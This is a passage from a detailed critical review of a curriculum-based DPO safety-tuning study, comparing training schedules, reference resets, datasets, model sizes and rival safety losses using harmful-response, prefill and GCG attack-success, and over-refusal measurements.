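Staged-Competence did best both times. Among the other three, Sequential training fell from first to last and Sqrt-Competence rose from last to first. Staged-Competence's lead over the best simpler schedule fell from 8.1 to 3.9 points.

Sequential training comes closest to testing order alone. It achieved 31% of the gain from Staged-Competence in November, down from 50% in May. By the November estimate, which is the better one, sorting the pairs produces less than half of the gain. A better schedule might produce a larger gain from the same ranking, since Sequential training returns to the easiest pairs at the start of every epoch. But Sequential training's 4.2-point gain may have little to do with difficulty, because any fixed order might have produced it, including one that started with the hardest pairs.

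One can also ask whether the growing pool and the resets work better together than apart. In May, the separate gains of Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO add up to 11.6 points, well short of the 16.1 for Staged-Competence. In November they add up to 14.2, slightly more than the 13.6 that the combined method achieved. The apparent benefit of combining them in May came entirely from Qwen, as the results by model show:

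| Fall in points, May | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful responses** | | | |
| Sequential | 11.4 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Sqrt-Competence | 9.0 | −0.5 | 5.6 |
| Curri-DPO | 6.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Staged-Competence | 12.2 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| **Prefill and GCG attacks** | | | |
| Sequential | 10.7 | −0.2 | 6.2 |
| Sqrt-Competence | 12.7 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Curri-DPO | 8.1 | 12.0 | 5.4 |
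| Staged-Competence | 18.8 | 27.1 | 13.8 |

On ordinary harmful prompts, simple sorting produced most of Staged-Competence's gain for Llama and Yi. Under attack, it produced only about half as much gain as Staged-Competence for those two models, and none for Qwen. Only Curri-DPO and Staged-Competence, which reset the reference model, helped Qwen against attacks. When given the first words of a harmful answer, Qwen complied 51.7% of the time after standard DPO, 59.0% after Sqrt-Competence, 30.5% after Curri-DPO and 16.2% after Staged-Competence.

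The November results, unlike the May results, don't suggest that Qwen needed the resets, at least for ordinary prompts. Sqrt-Competence, which has no resets, went from slightly worse than standard DPO on Qwen in May to about 19 points better in November. That change is large enough to explain the whole rise in its three-model average. Its average gain on the other two models fell from 7.3 points to about 5.

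Both the seeds and the data split changed between the versions, so it isn't clear whether the May run was unlucky or the new training set happened to suit this schedule. Qwen had already proved sensitive to the amount of data under Staged-Competence. Either way, a single run on Qwen is weak evidence about which component matters, and the November averages come from only three runs.

Kumar and colleagues call their comparison of methods a systematic ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one does. The comparison varies the sampling and the resets, but all four curricula use the same ranking and start from the easy end, so it doesn't test whether a different ranking would have worked as well.

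### Deeper safety or more movement?

Kumar and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. One measure is the reward margin on held-out pairs, the quantity that jumped at each stage boundary:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

This margin was about 2.5 times as large under Staged-Competence as under standard DPO in November, and about three times as large in May.

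They then checked how far into a response the training had an effect. For each position $t$ in an unsafe response, they calculated how much less probable training had made the token there:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi^{(0)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi^{(0)}$ is the untrained model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. A suppression of 0 means training has not changed the token's probability, and a suppression of 1 means the token has become about 2.7 times less likely. In May, Kumar and colleagues averaged suppression over 200 rejected responses, up to position 128. In the November results, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under Staged-Competence.

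Those positions are a sensible place to look because a model under a prefill attack has to switch to refusing after the supplied opening. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method makes safety deeper and that this is why it resists the attack better.

However, "deeper" can mean that the effect on later tokens is larger, or that the effect is less concentrated at the start. Suppose standard DPO suppresses the opening tokens of an unsafe response by 10 and the later ones by 3, while another method suppresses them by 27 and 8.1. The second method has a much larger effect on the later tokens, but its effect is just as concentrated at the start, because both numbers have grown by a factor of 2.7. Showing that safety has spread further into the response would require comparing the increase at later positions with the increase at the first few. The reported increase at positions 20 to 100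 is also 2.7-fold, close to the 2.5-fold difference in reward margin, which is roughly what one would expect if Staged-Competence moved the model further in the same direction as standard DPO.

Training that moves the model further from its reference may still protect users, because resistance to a prefill attack depends on how unlikely the harmful continuation has become. But if the gain comes from that distance, a developer might get it with a smaller $\beta$, a higher learning rate or longer training, without ranking the pairs.

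Neither measurement shows exactly how far the model moved or in what direction. The reward margin leaves out the reference model, so it doesn't start at zero, and its starting value can be large. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same quantity averaged −38.6 on one dataset before any DPO training. If the margin starts at −40 and ends at 60 under standard DPO and at 150 under a staged method, the final margins differ by a factor of 2.5, but the increases, 100 and 190, differ by a factor of only 1.9. If it starts at 20 instead, the increases differ by a factor of 3.3.

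Suppression scores show that one unsafe wording has become less likely. The probability could have gone to a refusal, but it could also have gone to a different harmful answer, as Zhao and colleagues' criticism of the DPO loss would suggest. The fall in successful prefill attacks is therefore better evidence that the model recovers than the suppression scores are.

### Could the resets explain the movement?

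Because resetting the reference restores the gradient weights, it should increase movement even if the pairs are in random order. If a typical pair's log-ratio gap $g$ grows in proportion to its gradient weight, then after $t$ steps

$$g + \frac{e^{\beta g} - 1}{\beta} = kt$$

where $k$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. With $\beta = 0.1$, one can compare a run with a fixed reference to one of the same length with two resets:

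| Final gap with a fixed reference | Final gap with two resets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 147 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 267 | 2.7 |

The reported increases in margin and suppression fall within this range. The match is only suggestive, since the margin ratio depends on its starting value. Still, resets could plausibly produce increases of this size without any contribution from the order.

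The other May measurements also look as one would expect if the resets moved the models further. These are averages over the three models:

| Schedule | Resets the reference? | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | No | 87.3% | 62.4% |
| Sequential | No | 87.3% | 61.7% |
| Sqrt-Competence | No | 86.9% | 61.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | 89.6% | 61.3% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 89.7% | 60.1% |

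The two schedules with resets rank more held-out pairs correctly. They also lose more general knowledge than the other schedules, a common side effect of moving a model far from its starting point. Before DPO, the models averaged 64.3% on MMLU.

Movement from the resets can't fully explain the safety gain. Curri-DPO makes the same two resets as Staged-Competence, trains for about as many steps and ranks held-out pairs almost as well, but in November it reduced harmful responses only a third as much. In May, it ranked more held-out pairs correctly on Llama than any other schedule, yet it gave that model the smallest safety gain of the four. The Sqrt-Competence result also supports this. Its Llama model scored 55.9% on MMLU, almost the same as before training, yet its rate of harmful answers was 9 points lower than that of the Llama model trained with standard DPO.

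So either the direction in which the model moves matters as well as the distance, or sampling from a growing pool moves it further. The second is possible because each stage draws its first batches from little more than a hundred pairs, and repeated updates on so few pairs could push the model a long way in one direction before the rest of the bucket is added. Measuring how far Curri-DPO and Staged-Competence each moved the model from its untrained state would help decide between these explanations.

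### Fewer hard pairs

Under Sqrt-Competence, the model rarely sees the hardest pairs. Seeing them less often could help if they are too difficult or mislabelled, and it would help just as much if the remaining pairs came in random order.

Gao and colleagues tested this idea on general preference data. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. They measured difficulty by validation loss. Training on the easy pairs produced better results than standard DPO, but sorting those pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference. In the sorted runs, performance declined when training reached the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from leaving out hard examples and that order contributes little.

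They also tested whether sorting itself causes the decline, because a model that trains only on hard pairs may forget what it learned from the easy ones. Mixing some randomly chosen pairs into every sorted batch didn't help. This makes it less likely that Sequential training did poorly in November only because its batches lacked variety, although their experiment used a single model and measured helpfulness.

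Staged-Competence was safer on average than Sqrt-Competence in both versions, even though it gives the hardest third of the data its full share of training. If fewer hard pairs were the main cause of the safety gain, Sqrt-Competence should have been safer. Sequential training and Curri-DPO also improved on standard DPO, although they show every pair equally often. Training on fewer hard pairs might still explain much of the 9.7 points that Sqrt-Competence gained in November, but it explains the full method's gain less well.

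The hard end of this ranking may not contain the bad data either, because pairs with swapped labels tend to count as easy for an abliterated model.

### A growing pool in any order

Another possibility is that it helps to start with a small set of examples and add to it, whichever examples come first. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur designed an experiment to separate this effect from the effect of order in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). They trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

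Each curriculum had a difficulty score, a pacing function that set the size of the pool of training images at each point in training, and an order, which was easy to hard, hard to easy, or random. In the random version, the pool grew exactly as in the others, but images entered it regardless of difficulty. Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders and repeated every combination with three seeds.

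With a normal amount of training, the order made no difference. A random order gave the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. No order was significantly better than ordinary training.

That last comparison depends on choosing a fair baseline. Many of the curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 settings will usually look good by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best curriculum with the best group, and the apparent advantage disappeared. Kumar and colleagues tried far fewer settings, so this kind of selection is a smaller worry in their study.

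The results changed when training was short. The normal runs on CIFAR took 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. When Wu and colleagues cut this to 1,760 steps, an easy-to-hard order improved accuracy and a hard-to-easy order did not. At 352 steps, the easy-to-hard advantage was larger, and even growing the pool of training examples in random order consistently beat ordinary training.

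Order also mattered when between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were scrambled, with easy-to-hard training doing much better than the alternatives at every noise level. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions worked by keeping the wrongly labelled images out of the pool for the whole run. This is data selection rather than ordering, and it is close to what Gao and colleagues found for preference pairs.

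Wu and colleagues' main result, that order doesn't matter, may not carry over to safety tuning. Kumar and colleagues trained for about five passes through the data, which is equivalent to 1,760 steps in Wu and colleagues' experiments. By that measure, the safety tuning is closer to the short runs, where order did help. The comparison is loose, since the image classifiers started from random weights and a language model has already been trained extensively before DPO begins. Wu and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusions to tasks and training regimes unlike the ones they studied.

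In their work, similar networks learned the images in much the same order, easy ones first, even when the data was shuffled. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models trained on preference pairs. Adding images to the training pool from easy to hard didn't change this order, but adding them from hard to easy made the network learn difficult images sooner. If a model mostly learns the easy pairs first anyway, presenting them first may only reinforce what would have happened without a curriculum.

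### Unsorted stages in preference tuning

Two studies of preference tuning include a control that separates the effect of easy-to-hard order from the effect of training in stages. They divide the data into stages at random, keep the reference model updates, and compare the results with those from sorted stages.

Li and colleagues divided preference data into nine groups by prompt complexity and by how easy it was to tell the two responses apart. Their control, called Random Curriculum, used the same staged training but assigned the pairs to groups at random. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on two benchmarks that use a language model to judge answers: MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, and Arena-Hard, which reports a win rate.

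| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% |
| Sorted by distinguishability only | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| Sorted by both | 8.48 | 41.2% |

Random stages were no better than standard DPO across five random assignments. With Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset, random stages scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.68 for standard DPO and about 8.0 for the two best fixed orders. This is fairly good evidence that order can matter in DPO. The choice of ranking also seems to matter, since sorting by prompt complexity alone brought almost no benefit.

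The random-order control is imperfect because Li and colleagues replace the reference model only when the trained model has drifted from it by a set amount, so sorted and random runs can replace it a different number of times. They also suggest that random stages did slightly worse because the data changed abruptly between them. That seems unlikely, because randomly chosen groups should have nearly the same mix of pairs.

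In *sDPO*, Kim and colleagues trained SOLAR 10.7B, a language model from Upstage, in two stages, using the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. They started with a dataset of about 12,000 samples because, before this training, the model already preferred the right response more often on it than on the harder dataset of about 60,000 that followed. The model averaged 74.31 across four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. With the same data split at random, it averaged 72.56, almost the same as the 72.67 from ordinary DPO.

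Here too, resetting the reference model produced no gain without the easy-to-hard order. Kim and colleagues argue that each reset is itself a kind of curriculum, because a better-aligned reference sets a higher bar for the next stage. But the resets also raised the bar in the randomly ordered version, which showed no gain.

However, the meaning of "order" in this experiment is less clear, because the easy and hard stages were two different datasets. The sorted run therefore also ended with a long period of training on only the larger dataset. About two-thirds of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Training on the larger dataset last may have improved that score for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A run with the two datasets in the opposite order would have helped to rule this out.

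These results make it more plausible that the order contributes to the gain in safety, but they measure helpfulness and knowledge. On such benchmarks, moving a model too far can make its answers worse, which may cancel any benefit from the resets. In safety tuning, by contrast, an abliterated model starts out answering nearly every harmful request, and it scores better the further it moves towards refusal. Over-refusal on XSTest stays low throughout, so that test barely penalises moving too far. Unsorted stages could therefore fail on MT-Bench and still make a model considerably safer.

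### Which experiments would settle it?

Neither the May nor the November version of Kumar and colleagues' study includes a random ranking, a reversed ranking, unsorted stages with reference updates, or a version of standard DPO that moves the model equally far. Each of these would separate some of the explanations. A further control would keep the number of times each pair appears under Staged-Competence but shuffle all of those appearances. The table shows whether each control should retain most of the safety gain if a given explanation is the main one:

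| Control | Easy-to-hard order | More movement from resets | Fewer hard pairs | Growing pool in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged-Competence with random ranks | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staged-Competence from hard to easy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unsorted stages with reference updates | No | Yes | No | No |
| Standard DPO matched for movement | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled pairs with the same number of appearances | No | No | Yes | No |

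The most useful first control would be to rank the pairs at random. The model would still train in three stages with a growing pool and two resets, and some pairs would still appear ten times and others hardly at all, but the ranks would no longer be linked to difficulty. If the harmful response rate stayed near 9.9%, the preference alignment margin would be unnecessary. If it rose back towards 23.5%, difficulty would matter, either through the order or through the choice of pairs that appear most often. The control with shuffled appearances could then distinguish between these two explanations.

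Training from hard to easy is a more sensitive test than training in random order, because it should do worse than random order if easy-to-hard order helps. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares all three orders for language models trained on mathematical reasoning, keeping the data, training objective and budget the same.

Training on unsorted stages would also help explain the jumps in the reward margin. If the resets rather than harder pairs cause the jumps, they should still appear when every stage has the same mix of easy and hard pairs.

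Matching standard DPO for movement takes more care, because one first has to decide how to measure movement. The reward margin covers only the responses in the dataset. A broader measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the untrained model:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{(0)}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence compares the trained model with the reference model on responses that the trained model writes, so it also detects changes that the preference pairs don't capture. One could lower $\beta$ or train for longer until standard DPO reached the same divergence as Staged-Competence, measured on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If standard DPO were then as safe as Staged-Competence, a developer could skip the curriculum and adjust one setting instead.

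Each control would need several seeds, given how much the results for Qwen changed between versions. Order may also affect the consistency of training more than the best result it can reach. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports this pattern in language models trained to design neural networks. A random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at most steps, but its results varied much more from one epoch to the next. In one epoch, none of the 15 generated networks worked. This is weak evidence because there were so few networks per epoch, but it is a reason to compare the spread between runs as well as the average.

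Kumar and colleagues report that each run took 10 to 13 GPU-hours, so testing random ranks on all three models with three seeds each would take roughly 90 to 120 GPU-hours, about a fifth of what their main experiments used.

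## Do the gains hold for other models, other data and against other methods?

Kumar and colleagues also compared Staged-Competence with standard DPO on smaller models, with fewer preference pairs, on a larger dataset and on models that already refuse harmful requests. Staged-Competence did better in almost every case, but the gain ranged from nothing to 35 percentage points. Each comparison used a single training run per method, so these results are less reliable than those for the 8B and 9B models, which are averaged over three seeds.

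### Model size

The size experiment uses Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much lower the rates were under Staged-Competence than under standard DPO, in percentage points:

| Model | Publisher of the abliterated version | Fall in harmful responses | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | mlabonne | 1.6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | mlabonne | 13 | 26 to 27 |
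| Qwen3-8B | Goekdeniz-Guelmez | 29 | 26 to 27 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the curriculum becomes more valuable as models grow, but the gain grew mainly because standard DPO did worse on the larger models. Standard DPO's harmful response rate was at most about 10% on the smallest, which left little to improve, and 32.9% on the largest. Staged-Competence ended with a rate of 2% to 8% at every size.

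Size may not be the reason, because the 8B model also comes from a different publisher and had extra fine-tuning after abliteration. The training settings could also be the reason, since all three sizes used the same learning rate and LoRA rank, and an adapter of fixed rank is a smaller share of a larger model.

Gains can also differ a lot between models of similar size. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B gained about three times as much as Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

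The step from 1.7B to 4B is better evidence, because the same publisher produced both models. The gain rose by about 11 points on harmful responses and by more than 20 on attacks. In the three-seed experiments, standard DPO's harmful response rate on Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points across seeds, depending on the benchmark. If the smaller models vary as much, the 11-point rise could be chance. Attack success varied by only about 4 points, so the larger rise there is less likely to be chance. But the gain on attacks stopped rising at 4B, which doesn't support the idea that the advantage keeps growing with model size.

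### Fewer pairs

To test whether Staged-Competence needs less data, Kumar and colleagues drew 50% or 75% of the pairs at random from each difficulty bucket, which preserved the mix of easy and hard pairs. The table gives harmful response rates averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
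| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence was at least as safe as standard DPO with all of them, on both models and every benchmark. This doesn't show that Staged-Competence uses data more efficiently, because it was already much safer on the full data and could get somewhat worse and still be ahead. That would require also training standard DPO on the smaller sets and seeing which method loses more. On Llama, where Staged-Competence lost almost nothing, standard DPO might lose almost nothing too.

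Qwen's results are more worrying. Halving the data raised its rate from 4.0% to 46.0%, well above the rate for standard DPO on the full data. If the number of epochs stayed the same, this also halved the training steps, from 1,370 to about 680. Training for twice as long on half the pairs would show whether Qwen needs more varied data or just more updates.

The same experiment raises a doubt about the reward margin. Kumar and colleagues report that the margin grew faster under Staged-Competence with 50% of the data than under standard DPO with all of it. If that was also true for Qwen, the model separated safe and unsafe responses more widely but still answered more of the harmful prompts.

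The smaller training set in November is enough to explain most of the rise in Qwen's harmful response rate between the two versions of the study. A straight line between the May results for 75% and 100% of the pairs gives a rate of about 11.5% at the November size, and the November average was 13.3%.

### A larger and noisier dataset

BeaverTails is a public dataset that gives several responses to each prompt, with safety labels from annotators. Kumar and colleagues paired every safe response with every unsafe response to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This produced 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as in PiKacHHU. BeaverTails overlaps with PKU-SafeRLHF, which the same group released, so Kumar and colleagues removed every prompt that appeared in their existing data.

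The table compares harmful response rates after training on each dataset, using single runs in both cases:

| Dataset and method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PiKacHHU, standard DPO | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| PiKacHHU, Staged-Competence | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| BeaverTails, standard DPO | 72.2% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails, Staged-Competence | 65.6% | 23.2% |

For Llama, the choice of data mattered far more than the schedule. The model answered about two-thirds of harmful prompts after Staged-Competence training on BeaverTails, but less than a quarter after standard DPO on PiKacHHU with a quarter as many pairs. The schedule mattered more for Qwen, which was safer after Staged-Competence on BeaverTails than after standard DPO on PiKacHHU.

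A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably check the data first. A better schedule might compensate for poor preference pairs, as it seems to have done for Qwen, but the Llama results show that one can't count on it.

It is less clear why BeaverTails is worse. After training, both models ranked only 61% to 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with 87% to 91% on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier.

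They paired every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe one, which could multiply labelling errors. Suppose a prompt has three responses labelled safe and four labelled unsafe, which makes 12 pairs. If one of the "safe" responses is harmful, one label in seven is wrong, but that response is the chosen one in four of the 12 pairs.

BeaverTails may also be less varied than PiKacHHU, although it is larger. Its 45,175 pairs come from only 4,617 prompts. In PiKacHHU, fewer than 300 training pairs shared a prompt with any of the 3,278 pairs set aside for validation and testing, so most pairs probably have their own prompt. If so, PiKacHHU contains about twice as many distinct prompts as BeaverTails.

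A third difference is the source of the safety standard. Training on PiKacHHU teaches a model GPT-4o-mini's standard, which is also used in the tests. The BeaverTails annotators may have judged safety differently.

The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. An experiment could do so by training both methods on equal numbers of pairs from the same sources, with and without the GPT-4o-mini filter. This experiment would also show whether the curriculum helps more or less when labels are wrong. For a model that complies with nearly everything, the preference alignment margin tends to put mislabelled pairs first. This could explain why the curriculum helped Llama so little on BeaverTails, but Qwen complied almost as often before training and improved far more.

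Kumar and colleagues repeated the data-efficiency test on BeaverTails with Qwen. The harmful response rate was 24.4% with half the pairs, 20.8% with three-quarters and 23.2% with all of them. They suggest that Staged-Competence becomes more data-efficient as the dataset grows.

A simpler explanation is that many of the pairs are redundant. Prompts have about ten pairs on average, and a random half of the data has only a 0.1% chance of leaving out all ten pairs for a given prompt. Half of the BeaverTails training set is also still about 18,000 pairs, more than twice the whole PiKacHHU training set. The result shows that one can discard many pairs per prompt, but not how many prompts one needs.

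### Models that already refuse

Few developers start from an abliterated model, so it matters whether the curriculum also helps ordinary releases. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original versions of the three models. The harmful response rates below are for standard DPO, followed by Staged-Competence:

| Model | AdvBench | SorryBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.7% → 3.8% | 0.7% → 0.0% |
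| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 4.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 0.2% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 3.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

The average over all nine cells falls from 2.1% to 1.3%. Both figures are for models given DPO training on top of their original safety training. There are no figures for the released models before DPO training, so it's unclear how much either method improved on them.

Only SorryBench leaves much room for improvement. Its percentages correspond to 450 prompts, so the total number of harmful answers over the three models fell from 77 to 54. If the two counts varied independently, chance would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time, even without variation between training runs. The results are better described as consistent with a small benefit than as confirmation that the curriculum transfers to models with existing safety training, which is how Kumar and colleagues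 regard them.

A more serious omission is the lack of jailbreak results for these models. Ordinary releases already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests and fail mainly under attack, so a better schedule could make a practical difference there. Over-refusal results are also missing, and further training towards refusal could make an already cautious model too cautious.

A model that refuses some prompts and answers others would also be a better test of the difficulty score than one that complies with nearly everything.

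### Untested conditions and replication

Kumar and colleagues do not test full fine-tuning, a stronger sentence encoder or substantially larger models. They point out that full fine-tuning gives a model more capacity to overwrite what it learned from the curriculum. This is a particular concern for a staged schedule, because the last stage contains none of the pairs from the first two. But standard DPO might also benefit from the extra capacity, so the gap between the two methods could widen or narrow.

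They also say that Staged-Competence does not depend on the loss and can be applied to other DPO variants and to goals other than safety. This is plausible, since the method changes only the data schedule and the reference model, but all their experiments use the standard DPO loss on safety data.

All the results so far come from the researchers who proposed the method. They have released their code and dataset, and training fits on a single graphics card, so independent replication would be fairly easy. It should include models from other families and another publisher's abliterated version of Qwen3-8B. The version that Kumar and colleagues used produced the largest falls in harmful responses in the main, size and BeaverTails experiments, so the case for a large effect depends heavily on one unusual model.

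### Changing the loss instead of the schedule

Like the dual-objective method, four recent methods try to make DPO safer by changing its loss or its weights, but they address different weaknesses.

**SafeDPO.** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use separate safety labels to correct the preference data. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them. It discards pairs with two unsafe responses. For pairs with one response of each kind, it then uses the loss

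$$-\log\sigma(\beta g - \Delta)$$

where $g$ is the log-ratio gap and $\Delta$ is a positive constant. A pair's gradient weight becomes $\sigma(\Delta - \beta g)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 2$, the weight starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 and falls to 0.5 only when the gap reaches 20. The model therefore keeps learning from a pair for longer, which is also an effect of resetting the reference model. *BSO* (2026), which proposes another safety loss, criticises this margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the underlying objective.

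SafeDPO's conference slides report a safety rate close to 100%, though its answers became more conservative. According to its abstract, the method works on models with up to 13 billion parameters. On PiKacHHU, SafeDPO would have no pairs to swap or discard because the filter has already dealt with them, so only the margin would distinguish it from standard DPO.

**Balanced DPO.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a model often "comprehends" one response in a pair better than the other and then overfits to it. They measure comprehension by mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which is how much less uncertain the model is about a response's tokens once it has seen the prompt. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then get different weights:

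$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2\,I(x,y^-)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y^+)^{\alpha} + I(x,y^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2\,I(x,y^+)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y^+)^{\alpha} + I(x,y^-)^{\alpha}}$$

The method uses $\alpha = 1.5$, so if the safe response has twice the mutual information of the unsafe one, its weight is 0.52 and the unsafe response's is 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall size of the gradient close to that of standard DPO.

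On StrongReject, a set of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses from Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 84.0% under standard DPO to 92.0%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also split their training data into one half with well-balanced pairs and one with unbalanced pairs. Training on the unbalanced half produced larger reward margins but less safe models. This is another reason not to treat Staged-Competence's larger margin by itself as evidence of safety.

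In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first train a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They noticed that some failures combine sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse, so they apply the DPO loss separately to the reasoning and the answer. They give more weight to the part in which the chosen and rejected responses differ more in harmfulness. If a judge's harmfulness scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 3 for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

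On Llama-2-7B, 20 jailbreak techniques had an average success rate of 3.4% with the new method, compared with 9.1% with standard DPO. Much of the difference came from prompts in other languages, where the rate fell from 26.4% to 4.1%. The comparison also includes the benefit of training the model to reason, so the new weights may not explain the whole difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was already 1.0% with standard DPO, and it was 0.8% with the new method.

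**Suan.** Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, base each pair's weight on the model's current probabilities, without comparing them to the reference model:

$$\sigma(-h-\tau)$$

Here $h$ is the reward margin, the log-probability of the safe response minus that of the unsafe one, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. With their setting of $\tau = 1$, the weight is 0.27 if the two responses are equally likely and almost zero if the safe one is ahead by 10 in log-probability. Pairs the model already ranks correctly therefore contribute very little from the first step, whereas in standard DPO every pair starts with the same weight. A second term in the loss keeps the probabilities of both responses close to those in the reference model.

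Suan mainly reduces over-refusal. Averaged over eight models, it refused 7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 25% for standard DPO. On harmful prompts, standard DPO had the lower rate in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Cherednichenko and Klypa discount some of the low rates in their results because the quality of the models' answers had collapsed.

### Why these results can't be ranked

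These studies start from different models and use different training data and tests. In the table, "harmful" means the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully:

| Method | Starting model | Test | Standard DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged-Competence | Abliterated Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, harmful | 45.9% | 9.7% |
| Suan | Qwen3-8B base model after instruction training | AdvBench, harmful | 2.0% | 11.9% |
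| SafeDPO, as tested by Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | StrongReject, harmful | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Balanced DPO | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | StrongReject, harmful | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | Llama-2-7B base model after reasoning training | 20 jailbreak techniques, attack success | 9.1% | 3.4% |

The problem is clearest in the first two rows. Both studies trained a version of Qwen3-8B with standard DPO and tested it on AdvBench, but the results were 45.9% and 2.0%. Before DPO, the abliterated model gave harmful answers to 94.4% of the prompts and the other model to 18.7%. Cherednichenko and Klypa also used a learning rate four times as high, trained for one epoch instead of five, and built their preference pairs differently. Their standard DPO model refused 23.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Kumar and colleagues' model refused none.

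The performance of standard DPO varies, so a new method can look impressive because the baseline is weak. The low baseline for a similar model elsewhere makes it more important to tune standard DPO before concluding that Qwen needs a curriculum.

Relative reductions don't solve this, because they also vary between models. Alignment-Weighted DPO lowered attack success by 63% on Llama-2-7B but by only 19% on Llama-3.1-8B. SafeDPO's results also differ between studies. In experiments by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B trained with SafeDPO gave safe responses to 72.2% of StrongReject prompts, far below the near-perfect rate on the SafeDPO slides. Under the GCG attack, it was safe only 46.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for standard DPO.

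A fair comparison would use every method to train the same models on the same pairs, give each method an equal tuning budget, and test the results with the same attacks and judge. It would also report over-refusal and general ability. PiKacHHU would suit SafeDPO, Balanced DPO and Suan, but Alignment-Weighted DPO also needs responses that include reasoning.

One could use the Staged-Competence schedule with a different loss, so the methods aren't necessarily alternatives. Suan would be an interesting choice because its pair weights don't depend on the reference model. Resetting the reference restores the pair weights in DPO, but in Suan it would only change the model that the second term of the loss pulls towards. If the staged schedule still made Suan much safer, restored pair weights could not be the explanation.

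## Does preference tuning in general favour easy pairs or hard ones?

Most research on difficulty in DPO concerns helpfulness, and its advice seems contradictory. Gao and colleagues got better models by dropping the hardest half of their preference pairs, while Qi, Xu and Jin did so by keeping only the hardest tenth.

Both sets of results suggest that the very hardest pairs do harm and that the very easiest teach little by themselves. The results conflict over the pairs in between, at least on the one dataset that both groups used. A likely reason is that the groups score difficulty differently, and so count different pairs as hard.

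### The first staged curriculum

*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO to use prompts that have several responses of varying quality.

Kumar and colleagues describe a curriculum in which the best response to a prompt is the chosen one in every stage. The model learns to avoid better and better alternatives, ending with the second-best response.

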